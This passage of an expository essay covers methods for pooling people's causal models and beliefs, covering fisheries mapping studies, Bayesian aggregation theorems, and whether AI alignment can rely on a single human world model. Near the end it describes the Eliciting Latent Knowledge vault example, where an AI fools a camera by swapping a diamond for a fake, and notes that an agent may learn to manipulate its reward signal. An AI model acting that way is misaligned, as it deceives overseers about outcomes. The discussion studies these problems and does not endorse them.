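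A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Of all the strong arrows in either the pooled map or the scientists' map, about 70% appeared in both. The figure was 53% to 63% for the separate groups' maps and about 30% for an average of randomly generated maps. The participants therefore had some relevant knowledge, and their pooled map matched the scientists' map more closely than any single group's did.

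A map can agree with the scientists' map and still be wrong about pike. Aminpour and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists' map may not represent the best available science, but argue that its flaws affect every comparison equally. That argument would fail if the crowd shared the scientists' mistakes, because each shared mistake would raise the crowd's score. German anglers have to take a 30-hour course before they get a licence, so some of the agreement may come only from anglers remembering what they were taught.

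### Why pooling in two steps did better

Sampling more people eventually made the one-step map worse, while the two-step map kept improving. Aminpour and colleagues attribute this to social influence. Anglers talk to other anglers and read the same magazines, so they may share mistakes, which a large crowd then reinforces. But the researchers didn't measure who had influenced whom, and their formulas suggest two other explanations.

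The first is that two-step pooling gives more weight to people with more training. Anglers made up 62% of the crowd and fisheries managers 14%, but two-step pooling counts each group equally. Only 7% of the anglers had trained as fisheries managers, compared with 85% of the managers. Averaging the three groups equally raised the score from 0.36 to 0.56, and giving the managers 60% of the weight and the anglers 10% raised it to 0.59.

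The second concerns stray arrows. One-step pooling averages an arrow only over the people who drew it. If only one of the 218 people, an angler, draws an arrow from cormorants to algae with a strength of 0.9, the pooled map has that arrow at 0.9. This is the union rule again, and it makes maps pooled from many people dense. Suppose each person independently draws 1% of the arrows that don't belong in the map. Together, a group of 10 will draw about 10% of these arrows, and a group of 218 will draw about 89%.

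The median removes an arrow that appears in only one of the three groups' maps, assuming a missing arrow counts as zero. In the same example, the share of stray arrows that survive would fall from 89% to 45% or less. Stray arrows can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would also accumulate in the two-step map as the groups grew, and that map kept improving.

Like averaging probabilities, either method can also erase an effect that everyone believes in. This can happen if half the anglers think stocking a lake helps its wild pike and the other half think it harms the pike by the same amount.

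### Fishers and managers on striped bass

In *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021) studied the striped bass fishery in Massachusetts. In the version in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew maps online. They all had to include the same five concepts, among them prey and water temperature, but could add others. The researchers pooled the maps in two steps, again using the median. Eight fisheries experts then rated the three groups' maps and the combined map, without knowing which was which.

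| Map | Rating for structure | Rating for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups combined | 65% | 75% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

These percentages are ratings on a seven-point scale, converted to 0–100%, so 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the combined map's arrows were correct. Some of the experts came from the same agencies as the managers, which might have favoured the managers' map, but the combined map still did better.

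The ratings alone can't show that diversity was responsible, because the combined map drew on 32 people and the others on 8 to 13. The published article adds random experiments that compare groups' models with an ecosystem-based model used to manage fisheries. Groups with diverse knowledge also did better in these experiments, which don't depend on the opinions of eight people. *Stakeholder diversity matters* found a similar advantage for diverse groups in a bonefish fishery, though it pooled estimates of the stock's state and trends, not causal maps.

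The researchers also found that the combined map had more patterns such as feedback loops than random networks of the same size and density, and they took this as a sign that the crowd understood complex causation. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, because pooling can create a loop that nobody drew, as the vote on the second famine profile did. A loop in the combined map therefore need not reflect anyone's understanding, even though some loops in a fishery are real, since predators reduce their prey and a shortage of prey reduces the predators.

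### How far errors cancel

The main argument for pooling is that people make different mistakes. In *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts*, Richardson and Domingos (2003) learned the structure of a Bayesian network from several imperfect experts, then used data to refine the structure and estimate the probabilities. Their analysis showed that combining even a few unreliable experts can produce high-quality knowledge. They also found benefits in experiments with real and simulated experts in several fields.

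A simplified case shows why this works and when it stops working. Suppose each expert is right about whether an arrow exists 70% of the time, and the group follows the majority. In the middle column of the table, the experts' errors are independent. In the last column, all the experts are wrong about the same one in ten arrows, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, and their other errors are independent.

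| Experts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

With five experts, shared errors make almost no difference. They matter more in large groups, because the experts' separate errors mostly cancel out and the shared ones remain. So a successful trial with a small panel is weak evidence that asking hundreds of people would do much better.

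Data can correct some shared errors. If every expert thinks two variables are unrelated but the data show a strong correlation, the method can add a connection. But if every expert has an arrow backwards, observational data may not reveal it, since the reversed graph can imply the same independencies. Experts' opinions therefore matter most for the direction of arrows, where data are least able to correct them. For this reason, Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues study how to use several experts' opinions about cause and effect in *Exploiting Experts' Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks*.

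The same concern applies to pooling causal graphs from several language models. Models that learned from much of the same text could repeat the same mistakes, and asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. Testing the models on arrows that experiments have already settled can show how often they make the same errors. If two models are each wrong on 30% of these arrows, both would be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, and on 14% with the shared errors in the table. A group of human experts could take the same test.

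### Groups that build one network together

People can also discuss their models before combining them. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps small groups of beginners build a Bayesian network. The software uses a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, see one another's answers, usually under pseudonyms, and then revise their own. BARD users do this separately for the variables, the arrows and the probabilities. A facilitator can merge their work into a group network, or the group can adopt the highest-rated individual network.

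Korb et al. (2020) began a trial with 256 volunteers. They assigned 198 to teams that used BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software and pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Over five weeks, participants wrote reports on three problems with known answers, and markers scored the reports. Nicholson and colleagues report that the BARD teams did significantly better on all three. About half the people in each condition dropped out, but 21 of the original 25 teams were still submitting reports in the last week.

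The trial compared teams that had BARD software with individuals who didn't, so it can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the software. The researchers couldn't afford to also test teams with ordinary software. In an earlier experiment, 29 people who each worked alone with BARD wrote better reports than 30 who had Microsoft Office and general advice about reasoning, so the software probably accounts for some of the teams' advantage.

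The trial is also limited as evidence about pooling. The problems supplied the probabilities, so the teams didn't have to reconcile different beliefs about them. A facilitator could submit the individual report that seemed best instead of a combined one. For 23 of the 114 team reports, the facilitator submitted nothing, and the software chose the highest-rated report, or the longest one if too few people had rated the reports.

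Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues more directly tested the effect of seeing other people's graphs. Participants drew graphs for two problems, rated six other graphs for each, and could then revise their own. The revised graphs scored better against a model answer than the originals, and the highest-rated graphs scored better still. But Korb et al. explain that the six graphs came from earlier participants and had been curated by the researchers. People in a real group might have worse graphs to choose from.

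### Acceptance and better decisions

Scientists rated the striped bass maps, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the fishers would accept the combined map. BARD users did rate one another's reports, and most who answered a survey liked the software. However, people who had dropped out didn't take the survey, and someone can like the software without agreeing with the network their group built.

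*Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* connects this kind of mapping to people's right to be involved in decisions that shape their lives. If that is a reason for pooling, participants' acceptance of the shared map matters even when it doesn't make the map more accurate. The median did best in the pike study but could do badly by this standard. If all 135 anglers drew an arrow and nobody else did, the median would remove it, although the anglers were 62% of the participants.

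A more accurate map doesn't always lead to a better decision, either. Suppose a club can afford to stock young pike or restore spawning grounds, but not both. Stocking would add 100 adult pike and restoration 110. One map predicts 300 and 330, which is far too high, but a club using it would still correctly choose restoration. Another predicts 106 and 104, so it would score better on overall closeness, but a club using it would choose stocking and end up with 10 fewer adult pike.

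In the pike study, the anglers' map gave most importance to angling pressure, while both groups of managers emphasised habitat. Aminpour and colleagues say it is unknown whether a crowd could work out sustainable harvest rates. A pooled map might rank habitat above stocking, but it couldn't show how many pike a club's members can safely catch, because the values in a fuzzy cognitive map are only relative. A direct test would be to randomly assign some clubs to plan with a pooled map and others to plan as usual, then count the pike several years later.

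## Choosing actions when causal beliefs and values both differ

A group can choose an action without agreeing on one causal model. It can keep every member's model, work out what each one predicts for each possible action, and average the predictions. This avoids most of the trouble with arrows and loops, but a different problem arises when the members also want different things.

### Averaging predictions instead of merging models

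Suppose person i's model gives the outcome y a probability of Pᵢ(y | do(x)) if the group sets X to x. The group gives this model a weight of wᵢ, and the weights add up to one. The group's prediction is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(y | do(x))

For each intervention, the group takes a weighted average of its members' predicted outcome distributions (a linear pool), then picks the intervention with the best expected result. Members' causal graphs can have different arrows and even different variables, as long as every model can represent the intervention and the outcome.

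Averaging the experts' predictions gives a clear answer for the second famine profile, in which majority voting produced a loop. Two of the three graphs imply that guaranteeing the harvest would prevent famine, and one implies that brokering a peace would. If all three experts have equal weight and are certain of these effects, the chance of success is 2/3 for guaranteeing the harvest and 1/3 for brokering a peace. The method also works when experts agree that conflict causes famine but disagree about whether the effect runs through roads, fields or money. All three models predict that peace would help, so the average does too.

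However, the averaged predictions may not fit any causal graph. Suppose X and Y are fair coins that match on 80% of tosses. One person thinks X affects Y, and another thinks Y affects X. They agree on the probability of everything they could observe without intervening, but disagree about what happens if somebody sets one of the coins.

| | Model X→Y | Model Y→X | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
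| Probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Probability that X = 1 under do(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Probability that X = 1 under do(Y = 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

In the last column, setting either coin affects the other. No acyclic graph over X and Y allows this, even with a hidden common cause, because the arrow between them can run in only one direction. If it runs from X to Y, setting Y doesn't affect X. The group can use the last column to choose an action, but the column isn't a causal model of the usual kind.

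It does fit a broader kind, in which the arrows depend on the context. As Alrajeh and colleagues note, Halpern defines acyclic models more loosely, requiring only that the graph have no loop in any single setting of the outside factors. A may affect B in one setting while B affects A in another. For the coins, the extra outside factor is which person is right.

That factor stays the same from one toss to the next, so the group should keep the separate models after computing the averages. If each attempt to produce Y = 1 by setting X = 1 had an independent 65% chance of success, the probability of ten successes in a row would be about 1.3%. The group should put it at about 5.4%, because there is a 50% probability that every attempt has an 80% chance of success.

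### Weighting each model by its author's reliability

Alrajeh and colleagues propose a way for a policymaker to set the weights. She starts with a degree of confidence pᵢ in each expert and treats the experts' chances of being right as independent. The probability that exactly the experts in a set I are right is then

p_I = (product of pᵢ for everyone in I) × (product of 1 − pⱼ for everyone else)

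Two experts with incompatible models can't both be right, so she discards any set that includes both. She also discards the possibility that nobody is right. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and assigns each set's rescaled probability to its merged model.

In their example, the policymaker's confidence is 0.6 in famine expert 1 and 0.4 in expert 2. Her confidence is 0.5 in a third person, who accepts expert 1's graph and adds that government corruption causes conflict. Expert 2's model is incompatible with the other two.

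| Who is right | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only expert 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only the corruption expert | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Expert 1 and the corruption expert | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

Merging expert 1's model with the corruption expert's gives the corruption expert's model, which therefore has a total weight of about 0.54. To find an intervention's chance of success, the policymaker adds up the weights of the models in which it works. She can then compare that chance with the intervention's cost. A campaign against corruption could work only in the corruption expert's model, so its chance of success is at most 54%.

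The assumption of independence doesn't hold here, because the corruption expert's model contains all of expert 1's claims. The corruption expert can't be right while expert 1 is wrong, so the third row of the table is impossible. If we remove it and rescale again, the weight of the corruption expert's model falls from 0.54 to 0.41.

The procedure can also penalise experts for admitting doubt. Suppose two experts have incompatible models and the policymaker has a confidence of 0.8 in each expert, so each model gets half the weight. Then the first expert admits to being undecided between two models, which are incompatible with each other and with the second expert's. Alrajeh and colleagues would replace the first expert with two experts, and give each a confidence of 0.4. Their models would get 12.5% of the weight each, and the second expert's share would rise to 75%, although the policymaker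 trusts both original experts as much as before. The policymaker could avoid this by treating the first expert's models as alternatives of which at most one can be true, which gives weights of 25%, 25% and 50%.

### Learning which model is right

A group can update its weights when it sees what an action does. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that assigns probabilities to structural causal models, chooses interventions by their expected value, and learns from the results. The same method works for a group, which can update the models' weights as it would update members' weights in a linear pool.

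If the group with the two coins sets X = 1 and sees Y = 1, the weight of X→Y rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or about 0.62. After ten such results in a row, it would be 0.99. But the group would never learn anything about the arrow by only watching the coins, because any observation is equally probable under both models.

The group may therefore never find out whether X affects Y. Suppose Y = 1 is worth 1 to everyone, and everyone loses 0.2 in value if the group sets X. On the averaged prediction, setting X = 1 raises the chance of Y = 1 from 0.5 to 0.65, a gain of 0.15, which is too small to justify the loss. If X does affect Y, the true gain is 0.3, and the group would do better to set X = 1. A group that looks further ahead might run a few trials anyway.

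Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference with two stories. A governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people start breeding cobras, and he learns from the growing number of snakes that he was wrong. A tribe performs a ritual every morning in the belief that the sun wouldn't rise without it. Since they never skip a day, the sunrise always confirms their belief.

A group can also observe something that none of its models allows, such as the increase in cobras. The updating rule then fails because it requires dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues give the agent a fallback set of beliefs for each such observation. A group that keeps only its members' models has no fallback and would need to ask for new models.

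### Wanting the same policy for opposite reasons

When everyone wants the same results, averaging their predictions preserves unanimous preferences between actions. If every model predicts a better expected result from one action than from another, so does the weighted average. When people's values differ, averaging can fail to preserve a preference they all share.

Suppose Ann wants a quantity Z to be high and Bob wants it to be low. Ann thinks a policy has a 0.9 chance of making Z high, and Bob thinks it has a 0.9 chance of making Z low. Without the policy, both think high and low are equally likely. Each person's utility, a number for how much they value an outcome, is 1 if they get what they want and 0 otherwise.

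| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Total using any shared probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Policy at no cost | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Policy that costs each of them 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both members favour the policy, even if it lowers each one's utility by 0.1. But if the group assigns probability q to Z being high, the total expected utility before that loss is q + (1 − q) = 1 for any q, because the policy only changes which member gets what they want. A group that maximises the total would therefore be indifferent to the policy if it involved no loss and reject it if it involved any, although both members want it.

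Giving Ann and Bob different weights doesn't solve the problem. Let Ann's utility have weight a and Bob's 1 − a, and let q now be the group's probability that Z will be high under the policy. The group's expected gain, before subtracting the cost, is (2a − 1)(q − 0.5). Ann and Bob each expect to gain 0.4, so they both want the policy at any cost below 0.4. The group wants it at all those costs only if its own expected gain is at least 0.4. If q lies between Bob's 0.1 and Ann's 0.9, this requires either a = 1 and q = 0.9, or a = 0 and q = 0.1, so one person must determine both the group's values and its beliefs.

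When people with different causal beliefs and values all prefer the same action, it isn't obvious that the group should choose it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in enough trade and technology to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

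He rejects the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. In his view, a preference alone isn't a reason for anyone else to act. An outside observer who wants to follow the members' views has to use their reasons, and here those reasons conflict. He calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the members' agreement doesn't support it.

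Such an agreement would end if Ann and Bob learned the policy's actual effect on Z. If a trial showed that the policy raises Z, Bob would stop supporting it, and if it showed the opposite, Ann would stop.

Even a small disagreement about probabilities can produce a case like this. Suppose Ann gives drought a probability of 0.30 and Bob gives it 0.32. Take a spinner that stops in a marked area 27.5% of the time, and let E be the event that there is a drought or the spinner stops in that area. The probability of E is about 0.493 for Ann and 0.507 for Bob. Both would therefore prefer making Z low if E occurs and high if it doesn't to doing the reverse. Mongin proves that such cases always exist when two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, provided events can be divided as finely as we like.

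### What the impossibility theorems require

The theorems here assume that people are rational in the statistician Leonard Savage's sense or a closely related one. Each action leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. A rational person assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and prefers the action with the highest expected utility. To apply this to causal models, we can let a state specify both which model is true and the values of its outside factors.

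Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, consider procedures that meet four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group has them too.
- The group never chooses an option when another would be better in every member's own view.

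They prove that every such procedure makes one person a dictator over the group's probabilities.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asks instead whether a single group, with its members' particular beliefs and values, can have rational preferences that satisfy the Pareto principle. The answer depends on how much the members differ. The conditions are easiest to state in the version that Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proves for a finite number of states:

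- Suppose nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', even with negative weights. Then the group's utilities must be those of one member.
- Suppose that for each person there are two prospects between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Then the group's probabilities must be those of one member.
- If both are true, the same member determines both.

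Under a stronger Pareto principle, the group must prefer one option to another if at least one member does and nobody has the opposite preference. No rule satisfies this principle when members differ in both causal beliefs and values. Even making Ann a dictator fails, because if she is indifferent between two options and Bob prefers one of them, the group should prefer it too, but a group that copies Ann is indifferent.

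With two people, it is enough that their probabilities differ and that neither person's utilities are a rescaled version of the other's, with or without the sign reversed. If only Z matters, Ann's and Bob's utilities are exact opposites, so they are an exception. If the cost of the policy also matters, they are no longer an exception, because both dislike paying. Mongin notes that groups with less varied members may have solutions without a dictator.

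One option is to add up the values each person expects, given their own beliefs and preferences. For Ann and Bob, this gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 with the policy and 1 without it, so the group adopts the policy. But the group no longer has one set of probabilities and one set of values. Suppose we give each state, "the policy raises Z" and "the policy lowers Z", a probability of one half. The sum then amounts to valuing a high Z nine times as much as a low one if the policy raises Z, and a low Z nine times as much as a high one if the policy lowers it, so the group would approve of the policy's effect in either case.

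Theories that let the value of an outcome depend on the state permit this. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears in the most permissive of them, but he doesn't think this is much of a solution, because a person's preferences then no longer determine their probabilities. When he adds enough structure to recover the probabilities, versions of the impossibility return.

### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

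Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep a weaker form of the Pareto principle. Their example is a duel in which each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. But if both men's expected utilities are calculated with the same probabilities of who wins, the duel's total expected utility is −4, whatever those probabilities are.

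They therefore require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They call an option a lottery if it meets this condition. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. Their Theorem 1 shows that this holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities. (The theorem assumes that everyone is rational in Savage's sense and that events can be divided as finely as we like.)

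A condition about agreed probabilities can settle how to combine probabilities on which people disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event occurs and getting the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too and give the event a probability of 50%. Events can be divided finely, so there are enough cases like this to determine the group's probabilities for all other events, and the result is a linear pool.

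The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It allows negative weights, or one person to have all the weight. Gilboa and colleagues point out that further conditions, which Harsanyi and Mongin had already worked out, can make every weight positive.

When people have different causal models, the restriction removes most of the agreements that matter for action. The two people with the coins agree on the probability of everything they will see if nobody intervenes, so the group must follow their shared preferences about bets on those observations. But one thinks setting X = 1 gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.8, while the other thinks the probability is 0.5. Because they disagree on this probability, the intervention is not a lottery, and the group may reject it even if both want it.

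Whether an action is a lottery, with outcome probabilities everyone agrees on, also depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. The three experts who trace famine to roads, fields or money may agree on the chance that a peace deal would prevent famine. The deal is then a lottery if they care only about famine, but not if they also care whether the roads stay open, because they disagree about what peace would do to the roads.

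The same issue makes it hard to separate beliefs from values. Ann may want Z to be high only because she thinks a high Z creates jobs. If so, her utility for Z already contains a causal belief that Bob may disagree with. Mongin reports a similar criticism of economists who drop the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects but keep it for final outcomes. The criticism is that what they call a final outcome always has further uncertain consequences, so it is another prospect.

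### When people agree on a probability for opposite reasons

People can agree on a probability but disagree about the causes behind it. Suppose two experts want only to prevent a famine that is otherwise certain. Peace talks could prevent it, but only by producing a truce that lets food through. The first expert thinks that talks produce a truce with probability 0.9 and that a truce prevents the famine with probability 0.1. The second reverses these probabilities. Both therefore give talks a 0.09 chance of preventing the famine. They also agree that shipping in grain has a 0.2 chance, so both prefer to ship grain.

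If the group averages the experts' predictions for each intervention, it gets 0.09 for talks and chooses grain. Gilboa and colleagues' condition also requires 0.09, because both experts agree on it. But if the group first settles on the graph and then averages each link separately, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for talks and chooses them, although neither expert recommended them.

The second answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because each expert may be right about only one link. If the first expert is right about talks and the second about truces, the chance of success is 0.81. The experts agree on 0.09 by coincidence, and a group that looks only at their final predictions can't detect this.

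Mongin makes a related objection to adopting unanimous probabilities, using an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then gives a probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other probably drew a black one and says 10%. Someone who drew a black ball says 90%.

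If both say 10%, any linear pool gives 10%. But only someone who drew a white ball would say 10%, so both must have drawn white balls, and the total is certainly even. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider. A group should therefore try to find out why its members agree before adopting their shared figure.

### Other ways of combining beliefs

One reply changes how the group combines its beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) requires the group's preferences to be rational at each moment and to change correctly when the group learns something. He shows that, given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, the only rules that meet both requirements average values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Geometric averaging, also called logarithmic pooling, has the advantage of giving the same result whether the group pools its beliefs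 before or after learning. Averaging both values and beliefs linearly meets only the first requirement.

The rule fails when people are certain of different causal models. If one person gives Y→X a probability of zero and another gives zero to X→Y, the geometric average of their probabilities is zero for both models, so the averages can't be rescaled to sum to 1. If each person instead gives the other's model a 1% chance, equal weights give each model 50%. A group using this rule would therefore have to ask everyone to give each model a probability above zero.

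Another reply allows people to have ranges of probabilities. This may suit questions about causes better, since *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that it isn't clear whether one-off events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060, have objective probabilities. Suppose each person prefers one option to another only if it is better for every probability in their range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group can then satisfy the Pareto principle and still give everyone's values some weight, as long as at least one set of probabilities is in everyone's range.

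If Ann's and Bob's ranges share a probability, and each of them prefers the policy at every probability in their own range, both prefer it at the shared one. Their total expected utility at that probability is then higher with the policy, so their agreement isn't spurious. With their original opposite values, Ann and Bob would never both favour the policy if their ranges overlapped.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that the problem returns if the group also respects people's doubts. They consider the rule that if nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. In their example, a reform is worth 30 to one politician and −70 to another if international events go one way, and the reverse if they go the other way. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Both politicians think the probability of the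 first outcome is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform using a probability of 0.8, and the second expects the same gain using 0.2. Neither is willing to call the status quo at least as good as the reform, so under the rule the group can't either. Yet the two politicians' average utility from the reform is −20 whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when people's values are varied enough, the group can follow this rule only if it counts the values of just one person, or only those of people who share a single exact probability.

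They then limit the rule to cases where people's values don't conflict over the relevant outcomes. Suppose both politicians would gain 30 in the first case and lose 70 in the second, so the reform is worthwhile only if the first case has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the other's is 0.2 to 0.3, so neither would judge the reform at least as good as the status quo. An earlier rule would let the group adopt any range between 0.2 and 0.8, even 0.8 alone, and then approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents this. If you pick any one probability from each member's range, the group's range must include some weighted average of your picks. A group of experts with a common goal would therefore have to take account of every combination of their views, instead of selecting the ones that favour a particular plan.

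### Whether a group may override what everyone wants

Some people will object to these replies because they think nobody should overrule a choice that everyone affected has made. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, thinks this objection confuses two principles. One is a democratic principle that connects people's preferences with what should happen, and the other connects what is good for each person with what is good overall. He calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences with the general good.

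On this view, the right response to Ann and Bob depends on the group's task. If they are entitled to decide for themselves, their agreement can settle the matter even though one of them is wrong about what the policy does. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. An adviser whose task is to do what is best for Ann and Bob has to judge whether the policy raises or lowers Z, and the fact that they both favor it doesn't help the adviser do so.

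## Whether there is one human world model to aim at

An AI system that acts for many people is in much the same position as an adviser to Ann and Bob. It has its own model of what a policy would do, but it has to find out what people value, and they think about that in terms of their own models. Writers on this problem often talk as if there were one human model to learn from, though they don't all have the same person in mind.

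### Whose model the texts mean

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the footage correctly, the system has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

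As a test case, they assume that the system and the people who train it each reason with a Bayesian network. The reporter should calculate the value of each human variable from the system's variables. People might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the system records what is at every point in space. The reporter would then find the diamond's coordinates and check which human value covers them. The researchers worry that training will instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would give after watching the footage. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training examples may not distinguish between them.

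The people who label the training examples all share the same human network. In one example, an operator has found a way to fool the camera and an observer hasn't thought of it. The researchers attribute the difference to what each has noticed. If the operator explained the plan, the observer could follow it within the same network. A summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, likewise describes the task as mapping between "an AI's model of the world and a human's model". A single human model is enough for finding flaws in training methods, since nobody should rely on a method that fails even in this simple case. But if a method passed, it would still be unclear whose network the reporter should use when people disagree.

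In de Blanc's corridor example, a programmer wrote the agent's old model. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could assign values to the states of one concrete model and let a procedure translate them into every other model the agent considers possible, so every translation would start from the same model. He discusses other people only at the end of the paper, where he suggests that designers might learn from how humans reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

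Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tries to cover everyone. He proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up more together, wherever their wishes would then agree. His simplest example involves one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, and Yudkowsky says that in the sense that matters Fred wants box B, which keeps Fred's aim and drops his false belief.

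To combine many people's wishes, Yudkowsky looks for strong agreement rather than a majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one specific future. He was already revising these rules when he published them. He deals with mistaken beliefs separately, by supposing that everyone knows more.

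### An argument that there is no such model

The results of the earlier sections suggest an argument that "the human world model" refers to nothing definite:

1. People's values are about variables in their own causal models.
2. To restate those values in an AI system's variables, a designer needs a human model to translate from.
3. People's causal models conflict.
4. No rule combines all conflicting models into one under the conditions that a group would want.
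5. So there is no single human model to translate from.

Even if the argument is right about this, value transfer may still be possible. Translating Ann's or Bob's values requires that person's own model, but nothing in the list requires one model that serves for both. A shared model is needed only if we assume that the translation happens once for everyone. A designer who talks about "the human model" has made that assumption, so the argument is a fair objection to talking that way. Its strength depends on the premises.

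**Are values about variables in a person's model?** In Yudkowsky's example, Fred comes from remote islands where nobody has heard of AI. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want an AI system to fill the solar system with paperclips. His model has no variable for that outcome. This isn't much of a problem for the view that values are about variables in a person's model, because the paperclips would replace his family and his home, which his model does contain.

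*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. It argues that values are mostly implicit and come from mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function can represent them. If so, a complete map of what Fred believes might reveal little about what he cares about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function that assigns one number to each topping can reproduce all three choices.

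"Impossible" still seems too strong. A utility function can be very complicated, and it can take the context as an input. The pizza eater's preferences are still about onions and mushrooms, whatever order they come in. The premise therefore holds if it means only that people value things they can represent, but not if it means that a designer could read people's goals directly from their causal models.

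A designer could try to avoid needing a human model by rewarding the system for what its sensors register, since the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when the system's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also learn to manipulate the signal. In the vault example, this approach would reward the fake diamond as highly as the real one.

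People whose causal models conflict may still agree about most of what matters. Famine experts 1 and 2 have incompatible graphs, but they could easily agree on whether a particular child ate yesterday. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They think there is a good chance that these questions are enough. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and if AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can later settle the harder questions about what they want.

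This is probably the best reason to think that conflicting models needn't matter much, but causal disagreements can affect how people apply even simple words like "safe". A parent who believes that a vaccine does slow, hidden damage won't agree with a doctor that a vaccinated child is safe. Both can see that the child eats, plays and sleeps normally, but they disagree about what the vaccine will do.

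**Does the impossibility of a perfect rule matter?** The theorem about voting on arrows concerns rules that have to work for every possible profile. Humanity has only one profile at a time, and a simple rule might happen to work on it. But with eight billion people and a model of 1,000 variables, a threshold rule is certain to avoid loops only if each arrow needs the support of more than 99.9% of people. An arrow would then be left out if eight million people had never thought about it.

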